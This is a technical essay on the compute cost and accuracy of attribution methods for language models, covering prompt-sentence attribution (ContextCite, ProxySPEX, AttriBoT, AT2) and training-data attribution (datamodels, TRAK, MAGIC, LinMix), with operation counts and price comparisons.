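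The ProxySHAP paper also criticizes how ProxySPEX extracts interactions from the trees. The number of coefficients can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth, so deep trees become impractical. ProxySHAP calculates each interaction directly from the leaves, in time proportional to the size of the tree.

Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and a regression method called KernelSHAP-IQ. In many of the tests on tables, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which could favour any method that uses trees as a proxy. But ProxySHAP also did better on other kinds of model, including language models and CLIP. A linear regression with interaction terms was often competitive, and sometimes better than the trees, when there were few enough terms to list.

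The correction is of limited use on long inputs. For interactions of up to k units among n, its variance can grow as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of evaluations, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units, or when the number of evaluations is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For triples among 100 units, that means far more than 10,000 evaluations. In their test on CLIP, with about 60 to 72 units, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result. Without it, ProxySHAP, like ProxySPEX, reports the interactions of its trees, so on long inputs users of either method still have to check how well the trees predict the model's output on new masks.

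## Why the total cost grows with model size

Even with the same masks, attribution takes far more compute on a large model than on a small one. The total is

total cost = number of evaluations × cost per evaluation

The parameter count directly affects the compute needed for each evaluation. It affects the number of evaluations only indirectly, because larger models tend to come with more training data, longer prompts and more restricted access. Fitting the surrogate takes additional compute, but the amount depends on the masks and not on the model.

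### Operations per evaluation

For each token of text, a language model multiplies nearly every parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum. A forward pass therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate value. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, which brings the total for training to 6:

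forward pass ≈ 2 × P × T

training run ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) trained one model with 1 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens and another with 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens. It reports that the second used ten times as much compute as the first, which matches the formula.

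Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because each token passes through only some of their parameters and only these active parameters add to the computation. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token. Its forward pass takes roughly as many operations as that of an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model, though the hardware still has to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory.

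Long prompts are another exception. In attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which adds about 2 × layers × width × T operations per token for a prompt of T tokens, where the width is the length of the vector that represents a token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so attention adds about 7% at 4,000 tokens, matches the parameter term at about 61,000, and is twice as large at 128,000. Larger models need longer prompts for attention to match the parameter term, because the number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width, while the number of attention operations grows in proportion to the width.

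### How size affects the number of evaluations

Developers usually train larger models on more data. Baniecki and colleagues use at least 20 tokens per parameter to avoid undertraining. At a fixed ratio, doubling the parameters also doubles the training tokens, so each training run takes four times as much compute. Attribution may also need more runs, because with twice as many examples, a typical example might have half the effect, which takes four times as many runs to detect. Doubling the parameters would then multiply the total compute by 16. That factor is only illustrative, since effects may not shrink in exact proportion and the noise may also change.

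A longer prompt increases both the number of evaluations and the compute each one takes. Suppose the context grows from 128 sentences and 4,000 tokens to 4,096 sentences and 128,000 tokens, which makes each evaluation 32 times as long. LASSO then needs about 1.7 times as many evaluations if the same few sentences matter, least squares needs 32 times as many, and ProxySPEX, which uses 8n log₂ n evaluations for n sentences, needs about 55 times as many. Total compute grows by factors of about 55, 1,000 and 1,800 respectively, before counting the extra compute for attention over a longer context.

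However, larger models do not always accept longer prompts. The version of Phi-3-mini that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested accepts 128,000 tokens, while the larger Llama-3-8B accepts only 8,192.

Some of the most capable models also don't give users the output that a surrogate has to predict. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions across eleven models but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide token probabilities. Some other commercial services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. For a yes-or-no question, this is usually enough to get one evaluation from one request, because the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between their log-probabilities.

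Without any probabilities, the user has to count repeated answers, which is practical only for short ones such as "yes" or "no". If the model answers "yes" with probability p and the user collects r answers, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about

1/√(r p (1 − p))

When an answer has probability p = 0.5, sampling 100 answers estimates its log-odds with a standard error of 0.2. At p = 0.99, the same precision takes about 2,500 samples. An attribution with 32 masks would therefore take at least 3,200 requests, and its outputs would still contain sampling noise, much as the results of training runs do.

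### A budget for one prompt

For a context of 128 sentences and 4,000 tokens, a forward pass takes 6.4 × 10¹³ operations on a model with 8 billion parameters and 3.2 × 10¹⁵ on a model with 400 billion. The table shows the totals for four evaluation counts: the smallest and largest that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for ContextCite, the top of the range that Butler and colleagues used for ProxySPEX, and the count given by the approximate formula for SPEX. The times are for a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for an H100.

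| Method | Evaluations | Operations, 8 billion parameters | Processor time | Operations, 400 billion parameters | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5 seconds | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4 minutes |
| ContextCite | 256 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 41 seconds | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ | 34 minutes |
| ProxySPEX | 7,168 | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 19 minutes | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 16 hours |
| SPEX | 26,880 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 hours | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 days |

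These figures are for replacing each removed sentence with a placeholder of the same length. Deleting the sentences instead, as ContextCite does, would roughly halve the figures. For a mixture-of-experts model like Maverick, the figures for 400 billion parameters would fall by a factor of about 23.

The choice of method can affect the amount of computation more than model size does. SPEX on the small model takes 17 times as many operations as ContextCite with 32 evaluations on the large one.

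However, attribution multiplies the compute needed to answer a question by about the same factor for models of any size. Someone with enough compute to run a very large model can probably also explain an occasional answer with a linear surrogate. Explaining thousands of answers is harder, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues limited their test on Llama-3-70B to 32 evaluations per answer because of the compute required.

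### A budget for pretraining data

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Llama-3-8B, takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Training it on a random half of the data takes 3.6 × 10²³, or nearly 29 years on one of the processors assumed above. Ilyas and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 networks in 17 seconds.

Repeating their 300,000 runs with this model would take

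300,000 × 3.6 × 10²³ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁹ operations

That is 150,000 times the compute needed to train the model once. It would be enough to train 3,000 models with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each, which is about the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. A cluster of 100,000 processors would need about 86 years to do this much computation.

Even 300,000 training runs would not produce a datamodel comparable to that of Ilyas and colleagues, who had six runs for each training image. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 billion documents, so there would be only one run for every 50,000 documents.

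Sparsity could reduce the number of runs, but not by enough. Suppose only 50 of the 15 billion documents affect an output, and their effects are strong. LASSO's threshold is then about 2,300 half-size runs, which take as much compute as training the full model almost 1,200 times. Evidence from influence functions suggests that real influence is much less concentrated than this.

### Whether larger models are harder to fit

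If a linear surrogate fits a large model less well than a small one, the user also needs extra evaluations to estimate interactions. Nobody seems to have published a good test of whether the fit worsens with size, which would compare R² across several sizes of one model family using the same prompts, answers and masks.

The closest evidence comes from Trinh and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen models, in which ContextCite had a lower LDS on the larger model. The LDS of AttriBoT, which does not fit a surrogate to random masks, fell just as much on two of the three datasets. The LDS sums each method's sentence scores, so both methods would be less accurate if the sentences' effects were less additive in the larger model. But the two models may also have given different answers, and some answers are harder to attribute than others.

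Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, found that a different kind of linear approximation instead became more accurate in larger GPT-2 models. They added a small vector to a model's internal state at one layer, measured the effect on the final state, and predicted this effect with a linear model of only 32 dimensions. Across layers, the average correlation between predicted and measured effects was about 0.68 for GPT-2, 0.74 for GPT-2-medium and 0.997 for GPT-2-large.

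This experiment is weak evidence about masks. Almost any smooth function is close to linear for small enough changes, so the experiment mainly tests whether 32 dimensions are enough to describe the response. A mask that deletes half the sentences in a prompt makes a large change. GPT-2-large also has fewer than a billion parameters.

Research on interactions does not settle the question either. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measured how much interactions between words changed after trivial prompt edits, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". Interactions were more stable in larger models, mainly those among small numbers of words. But a stable interaction can still be large enough to make a linear fit inaccurate.

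Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, found that more advanced models shared more of their interactions, and that the shared ones tended to involve fewer words. Most of their models have between 7 and 15 billion parameters, and the more advanced ones are often newer rather than larger. A method like ProxySPEX might find these simpler interactions more easily, but a linear surrogate would still miss them.

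Users of large models therefore have to measure how well the surrogate fits themselves. Testing it on 32 new masks would double the number of evaluations for a 32-evaluation fit, but it would add less than half a percent to ProxySPEX's total in the table.

### Coarser units and cheaper evaluations

The simplest way to reduce the number of evaluations is to use fewer, larger units. Grouping 128 sentences into 16 paragraphs cuts the minimum for least squares from 129 evaluations to 17, and ProxySPEX's budget from 7,168 to 512. The user can then split only the highest-scoring paragraphs into sentences. Larger units can also improve the fit. Two sentences in the same paragraph that repeat a fact no longer interact, because every mask keeps or removes them together. But if the fact appears in two different paragraphs, both paragraphs may score too low for the user to split them. Smaller units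 may take more evaluations, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note about attributing an answer to single words instead of sentences.

Running several masked prompts together in a batch saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. With short prompts, a processor spends much of its time loading parameters from memory, and a batch lets it load them once for many prompts. A single prompt of 4,000 tokens already keeps the processor busy with computation, so the main way to finish sooner is to spread the evaluations over more processors.

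Reusing calculations from the full prompt saves leave-one-out about half its work, but it saves almost nothing with coin-flip masks. In a standard language model, the internal values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a masked prompt can reuse everything up to the first removed sentence. With coin-flip masks, that sentence is on average the second one in the context.

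For attribution to training data, a researcher can save much more compute by studying fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 1.5 million times fewer than pretraining it. Even 300,000 runs on random halves of the fine-tuning data would use only a tenth of the compute of one pretraining run. However, the regression can estimate the influence of only the fine-tuning examples, because the pretraining data are the same in every run.

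Attributing an output to pretraining data requires much larger units than single documents. *GUDA* (2026) studies image generators and uses groups such as all the training pictures in one artistic style. Measuring the effect of leaving out each of N groups takes N + 1 training runs, one without each group and one with all of them. With 24 groups, this would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the 8-billion-parameter model, half as many as training a single 400-billion-parameter model. *GUDA* describes this retraining as impractical for large models and instead makes the finished model unlearn each group.

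### Attribution to domains of text

LinMix attributes a language model's performance to whole domains of its training text. Baniecki and colleagues divided 200 billion tokens of web text into either 24 topics or 288 combinations of topic and format, such as academic writing about science. They trained many small models on different mixtures of these domains and measured how well each model predicted the text of a benchmark. A linear fit to the results gives one weight per domain.

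Every run uses the same number of tokens, so leaving out one domain makes room for more text from the others. A domain's weight therefore measures its value relative to the average domain, and a negative weight does not necessarily mean the domain is harmful.

To create a mixture, LinMix orders the domains randomly and fills each one up to a cap until the tokens run out. At most one domain ends up partly filled, and the rest are either at their caps or absent, much as in an ordinary mask. The next run uses the reverse order, so domains that were absent from the first mixture come first. In the main experiments, each cap is about six times the domain's natural share of the corpus, so the domains in one mixture together make up about a sixth of the corpus.

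Earlier methods draw mixtures at random around a smoothed version of the corpus's natural proportions. With 288 domains, the mixtures that satisfied the caps were so similar that scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, varied only a fifth as much as with LinMix's mixtures. At the same noise level, detecting an effect would take 25 times as many runs. Even with 1,024 runs, no surrogate fitted to the earlier kind of mixture, linear or nonlinear, predicted held-out scores with a rank correlation above 0.39. With LinMix's mixtures, a linear surrogate did about as well as the best nonlinear one, and 512 runs gave a better fit than 1,024 runs with the earlier kind.

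Baniecki and colleagues then used the weights to choose the training data for models with 1 billion parameters. With 288 domains, these models were 11% more accurate on average than those from the best nonlinear method. This is a useful test of the weights, but it only shows that they lead to a good mixture, not that each of the 288 weights is accurate.

The training formula gives the price of these attributions:

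| Domains | Small models | Parameters each | Tokens each | Total operations | Compared with training the 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 512 | 30 million | 1 billion | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.5 times |
| 288 | 1,024 | 60 million | 2 billion | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 times |

For the finer division, attribution took more compute than training the model that used it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the same 1,024 runs would add 0.002% to the training compute, but the weights would have to remain valid at that size. Baniecki and colleagues found that a linear fit to models with 30 million parameters ranked the results of models with 60 and 100 million parameters almost correctly, with correlations of at least 0.95, but a model with 400 billion parameters is 4,000 times as large as the largest of these.

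## Cheaper estimates from gradients and smaller models

A single trained network contains some information about which examples shaped it. A gradient lists how much an output would change with a small change in each parameter, and one backward pass computes it. If training on an example moves the parameters in a direction that also raises the output on a test example, the training example probably helped. TRAK, introduced in 2023 along with the LDS, uses this idea to estimate datamodel weights.

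### How TRAK avoids retraining

Statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no questions. Park and colleagues apply it to a neural network in five steps:

1. Approximate the network's output by a straight line in its parameters. Near the trained parameters θ*, the log-odds of the correct answer on an example z are about f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z)·(θ − θ*). The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input is the gradient ∇f(z).
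2. Multiply every gradient by a random matrix. This shortens it from one number per parameter to k numbers and roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
3. Calculate a score for each training example with the formula below.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results to smooth out differences due to chance.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, much as LASSO does.

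The formula in step 3 is

τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φ(z) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the test example and of training example i, Φ is the table of all the training examples' shortened gradients, and pᵢ is the network's probability for the correct answer on example i. An example that the network already answers with near certainty gets a score close to zero. The middle factor divides the credit among similar examples. If k were 1 and n training examples all had the same gradient as the test example, each would score (1 − p)/n.

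Shortening the gradients makes the calculation feasible. For a network with 10 million parameters, the full gradients of 50,000 pictures would fill about 2 terabytes. Shortened to k = 4,000 numbers each, they fill 0.8 gigabytes.

Unlike a datamodel, TRAK assumes that the model's output is linear in its parameters. This assumption can fail if removing data would change the parameters a lot.

### What TRAK achieved

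On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues applied TRAK to 100 saved copies of a ResNet-9 network. The copies came either from separate training runs or from different points in the same runs:

| Training runs | Saved copies | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.329 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.355 |

A twentieth of the training therefore gave 93% of the score. Stopping the runs early lowered the score more. With 100 runs and a k of 1,000, the LDS was 0.308 after 25 passes through the training set, 0.265 after 10 and 0.100 after one.

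Park and colleagues report that TRAK predicts about as well as datamodels do, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. The noise correction from Vary and colleagues suggests a larger gap in accuracy. Park and colleagues averaged five runs per subset, so noise limits the LDS on CIFAR-10 to about 0.77, and TRAK's LDS of 0.355 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46 with the noise-free output. The same correction gives about 0.67 for datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks. This comparison is rough because the two evaluations also differ in other ways.

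TRAK and datamodels rank individual training pictures differently. Among pictures with a nonzero datamodel weight, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.26 when TRAK used 100 networks and 0.19 when it used 20. Some of the difference must come from noise in the datamodels themselves. Three earlier gradient methods had correlations with datamodels of 0.03 or less. TRAK with 100 networks was about as effective as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks at choosing which pictures to remove to flip a prediction.

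Checking these scores took more training than producing them. For the check, Park and colleagues trained 500 networks per dataset, five on each of 100 subsets.

The largest language model tested in *TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* was mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters. The paper fine-tuned it on short texts that state facts, then looked for the texts behind each fact it had learned. An ordinary keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state the fact. But removing the texts TRAK ranked highest and fine-tuning again lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the keyword search's choices and 12% for the texts that actually state the facts. As with ContextCite, the text that supports an answer may not be what caused the model to give it.

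TRAK still takes a lot of compute on pretraining data. It requires the gradient of every training example at every saved copy of the model, and computing one full set of gradients takes about as much compute as one pass through the data. For a CIFAR-10 network trained for 25 passes, one set adds little to the training compute. For a language model that sees its data only once, computing gradients at 100 saved copies would take about as much compute as 100 pretraining runs, even if all the copies came from a single run.

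### MAGIC: differentiating the training run

*MAGIC* dispenses with the straight-line approximation in the parameters and differentiates the whole training run. Each training example gets a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. All the weights are 1 in the original run, and setting one to 0 removes the example. The influence of example i is the derivative of the final output with respect to wᵢ. The predicted effect of removing a set S is then

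−Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples in S

This is still a linear surrogate, but its weights come from a derivative at the full training set instead of a regression over random subsets.

A model with one parameter shows what the derivative takes into account. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps. The first moves θ halfway towards 1, and the second moves it halfway towards 2, so θ ends at 1.25. With a weight on each example, the final value is

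θ = 0.5w₁ + w₂ − 0.25w₁w₂

The derivatives at w₁ = w₂ = 1 are 0.25 and 0.75. The first example has less influence because the second step partly overwrote its effect. Each derivative correctly predicts the drop from removing that example alone. Adding them predicts a drop of 1 from removing both, but the true drop is 1.25 because the sum doesn't account for the interaction in the last term.

Computing the derivatives requires working backwards through every training step, using the parameters from that step. Saving the parameters from every step would take too much memory for a large model. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which computes exact derivatives with a practical amount of memory. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that one replay takes about as much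 computation as training the model.

The *MAGIC* paper tests the predictions by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

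These are by far the best results for models of this size, but two features of the test help to explain them. MAGIC's fixed seed removes training noise, whereas some noise affects TRAK's LDS of 0.355. The test also removes only 1% of the data, which keeps it close to the full training set, where a derivative is most accurate. In the earlier example of two copies of the same picture, both derivatives are zero, so MAGIC would predict no effect from removing both.

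MAGIC also requires smooth training, which means roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the change in the output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Researchers can often make them smooth, but the attributions then describe the modified procedure. The work that introduced REPLAY modified training in this way for models with up to two billion parameters.

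Each replay attributes one output, so explaining a single prediction takes about one extra training run. The CIFAR-10 datamodels took 300,000 runs, but those runs covered 60,000 pictures. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a replay takes little compute when attributing an output to fine-tuning data, but about as much as all of pretraining when attributing it to pretraining data.

The output can also be an aggregate. *GUILD* (2026), which trains policies by imitation, uses MAGIC to estimate how each recorded trajectory affects a measure of performance in the target domain. Differentiation is linear, so one replay can attribute any weighted sum of outputs. Chen and colleagues use this to attribute many predictions with fewer replays. They choose a few weighted sums, run one replay for each, and approximate every prediction's attributions by the closest combination of the results. Finding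 that combination takes a second pass for each replay, running forward through training.

The approximation works if many predictions depend on similar training data. For example, if a prediction's attribution vector has length 5 and the replayed sums capture a part of length 4, the squared error is 25 − 16 = 9 and the LDS is about 4/5. Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the sums. MAGE is designed to keep the total squared error small, so it concentrates on predictions with large attributions. SPELL weights all predictions equally, which suits the LDS because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. Each did better than the alternatives at its own goal, on a ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. The LDS formula assumes that MAGIC's predictions are correct, so detecting MAGIC's own errors requires retraining.

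### Do small and large models respond alike to training data?

Another option is to run all the experiments on a smaller model and assume that the larger one would respond the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, using language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained a model of each size on each of ten text collections. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the collections that were good for a small model were also good for the largest.

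Models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train than the largest model, generally agreed closely with it. At 40 million parameters, or 370 times less compute, agreement broke down on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering, but the correlation was still high on the other four test sets.

Small models were useful even on multiple-choice tests where they did no better than random guessing. This is possible because the loss depends on the probability of the right answer, which can rise while the model still prefers a wrong one. Agreement on individual test questions was more mixed, with strong agreement for the great majority of questions in HellaSwag but weaker agreement in SQuAD.

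With only ten collections, the correlations are uncertain. A correlation of 0.9 across ten points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98. The collections also differ from one another far more than training sets that differ by only a few documents, so agreement about whole collections doesn't establish agreement about single examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to single examples on image classifiers. They calculated TRAK scores with narrow networks and used them to predict the outputs of the widest one. In one experiment, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. In the other, it fell sharply only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller. (The text gives the datasets as ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the figure's caption gives them as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.)

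These results are weaker evidence than they look, because when the LDS is only 0.21 to begin with, TRAK's errors and training noise account for most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 and could hide considerable disagreement between small and large networks. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate attribution method might show a different trade-off.

They also used attributions from small language models to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data were much better than a random selection at every small-model size they tried, down to 125 million parameters. But the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to a quarter of the large one's, while the agreement about whole collections held for much smaller models.

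Khaddaj and colleagues could check this because they had enough compute to train the 760-million-parameter model ten times. The same check on a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take ten much larger pretraining runs.

### Explaining an expensive model with a cheap one

When the units are parts of a prompt, a user of a commercial model pays for every evaluation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, list these prices in dollars per million tokens:

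| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B | free | free |

All these models date from 2024, so the price ratios matter more than the prices. At 1,000 requests per explanation, explaining 50 prompts takes 50,000 requests and costs over $100 with GPT-4o. The same input would cost about $3 with Qwen 7B.

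Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore run LIME or Kernel SHAP on a cheap model and use the result to explain the expensive one, after two checks. The first check, done once per task, computes explanations from both models for up to 50 inputs and measures how well each predicts the expensive model's answers. The cheap model passes if its explanations are, on average, at least 90% as accurate as the expensive model's. The second check compares the two models' answers to each new input. If they differ, the user computes the explanation from the expensive model instead.

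Their measure of agreement is the share of altered inputs for which the linear surrogate predicts the expensive model's answer. The table gives the results for LIME explanations of GPT-4o:

| Task | Explanation from GPT-4o | Explanation from Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 80.4% | 58.6% |
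| Chemistry, only where the models agree | 80.4% | 73.4% |

The clearest failure is in chemistry, where explanations from Qwen 7B are only 73% as accurate as GPT-4o's own without the second check and barely reach 90% with it. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that science questions often require exact calculation, where a small difference in ability can change how a model responds to an altered question. They expect similar problems with other tasks that require difficult reasoning.

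A high score on this measure is also weak evidence that two models rely on the same words. If 85% of the altered inputs leave the answer unchanged, a surrogate with every weight at zero would score 85%.

Tests on GPT-4o itself are more convincing. Liu, Yu and colleagues used explanations to choose which worked examples to delete from a prompt while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. Across eight tasks, explanations from smaller models allowed 91% as much deletion as GPT-4o's own. But random deletion also did fairly well, and the smaller models' explanations achieved only about two thirds of the possible improvement over it. They were nearly as good as GPT-4o's own at finding misleading examples that the researchers had planted. On film reviews, accuracy was 94.0% after removing the examples flagged by the smaller models' explanations, 94.2% after removing those flagged by GPT-4o's,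 and 87.1% after random removal.

The paper's headline saving for GPT-4o is 90.5%, which matches its average for small models run locally at no charge. At the listed prices, the average is about 87%. The saving is smallest for exam questions, at 79%, because the models disagree more often and the user has to pay for more GPT-4o explanations.

The first check can also use up the saving, because it may need GPT-4o's own explanations for as many as 50 inputs, which is the entire cost of the 50-prompt example. The method therefore makes sense only for users with many more inputs to explain. The check also recalculates a 95% confidence interval after each input and stops once the result looks clear, which raises the chance of a false pass above 5%. In practice, though, 98.9% of passes were correct on average.

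Some users could save as much without a second model by sending fewer requests. Going from 1,000 requests to 32, as ContextCite did, cuts the cost by 97%, about the same as switching from GPT-4o to Qwen 7B. The user still measures the model they want to explain, but 32 requests are enough only if the answer depends on a few units.

### Leave-one-out scores from small models

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) also uses small models in place of a large one, but it estimates leave-one-out scores instead of fitting a surrogate. It removes each sentence in turn and measures how much this lowers the probability that a small model assigns to the large model's answer. The small model doesn't have to be able to produce that answer itself.

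On HotpotQA, scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 and 0.88 with those from Llama 3.1 70B. This test compares the scores themselves, so it is more direct than the comparison for LIME. It is also easier, because the models come from the same developer and, according to Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, models within a family share an architecture and training data. A few very large scores can dominate a correlation, so Liu and colleagues also checked whether the small models find the large model's most influential sentences. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten included 85% of them.

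Rescoring the small model's highest-ranked sentences with the large model can reduce the remaining errors with little extra compute. For C sentences of T tokens each, exact leave-one-out takes about 2PT·C(C − 1) operations on a model with P parameters. Using the 8-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one reduces this by a factor of 8.75. With 100 sentences, keeping only the top ten and rescoring them with the large model adds just 8% to the small model's operations, because there are few sentences left and the context is short. But rescoring cannot recover a sentence that the small model ranked below the top ten.

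AttriBoT can also use the paragraphs-first shortcut from the previous section. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. These shortcuts, combined with reusing calculations from the full prompt, made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, so attributing an answer takes a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

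Small models may estimate a large model's leave-one-out scores less reliably when the large model can answer without the context, because a small model that never learned the fact would depend more on the sentence that states it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel had to compute the large model's scores to find out how often this happens, and users with a different kind of document would have to do the same for a sample of their prompts.

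### Learning to predict attributions

LIME, ContextCite and AttriBoT compute attributions from scratch for each prompt. *Stochastic Amortization* proposes training one network to predict the attributions for any input. Computing exact attributions as training targets would take too many evaluations, so the network learns from noisy estimates that need fewer.

This works if the noise averages out. With coin-flip masks, a single evaluation with output y gives a crude estimate of every weight, which is 2y for each unit it kept and −2y for each unit it removed. For the two redundant sentences from the first section, the four possible masks give the first sentence estimates of 2, 2, −2 and 0. The average is 0.5, the correct weight. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets for similar inputs, and its error splits into two parts:

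error against the noisy targets = error against the exact attributions + variance of the noise

The noise in the targets slows learning but does not change which attributions are best. A consistent bias does change them, so a network trained on LASSO estimates, for example, learns weights that are too close to zero.

Suppose the network is trained on 10,000 inputs with 32 evaluations each, or 320,000 in total. If it is then as accurate as a separate fit with 256 evaluations, it saves 256 evaluations on each new input and makes up for the initial 320,000 after 1,250 new inputs. Someone who wanted attributions for all 10,000 training inputs would benefit immediately, because the network's outputs can also replace the noisy estimates it was trained on.

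The user no longer measures the new input, so the network can be wrong about an unusual prompt without any sign of it. The training error doesn't help much, because most of it may be noise. A better check is to evaluate the large model on new masks for some inputs the network has not seen, and calculate R².

Attribution can also be learned with a far simpler predictor. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. Averaging these weights over all heads is unreliable, because many heads attend to tokens that have nothing to do with the answer. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head and scores a sentence by

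τ(sentence) = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to the sentence)

where the sum runs over all heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so there are only 1,024 coefficients to learn, and they are the same for every prompt.

To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 random masks on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes. A new attribution then takes less than half a forward pass. After about 2,000 attributions, AT2 has used fewer forward passes in total than fitting a separate surrogate to 32 evaluations each time. If each surrogate uses 256 evaluations, AT2 reaches this point after about 250 attributions.

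The evaluation of AT2 used 400 examples from each dataset and measured the LDS and the top-5 drop. AT2 matched separately fitted surrogates and was consistently better than average attention. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so learning them once may be enough for many tasks. For the model that writes out its reasoning, the sources also included its intermediate steps.

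AT2's scores rank sentences but don't measure how much each one matters, because AT2 learns by maximising the correlation between predicted and actual log-odds, and correlation doesn't depend on scale. Like other linear surrogates, it cannot represent interactions between sentences. It also needs access to the model's attention weights or internal states, which most commercial services don't provide.

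Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and prompts of 4,000 tokens, the 64,000 passes would take about six days on the processor assumed in the previous section.
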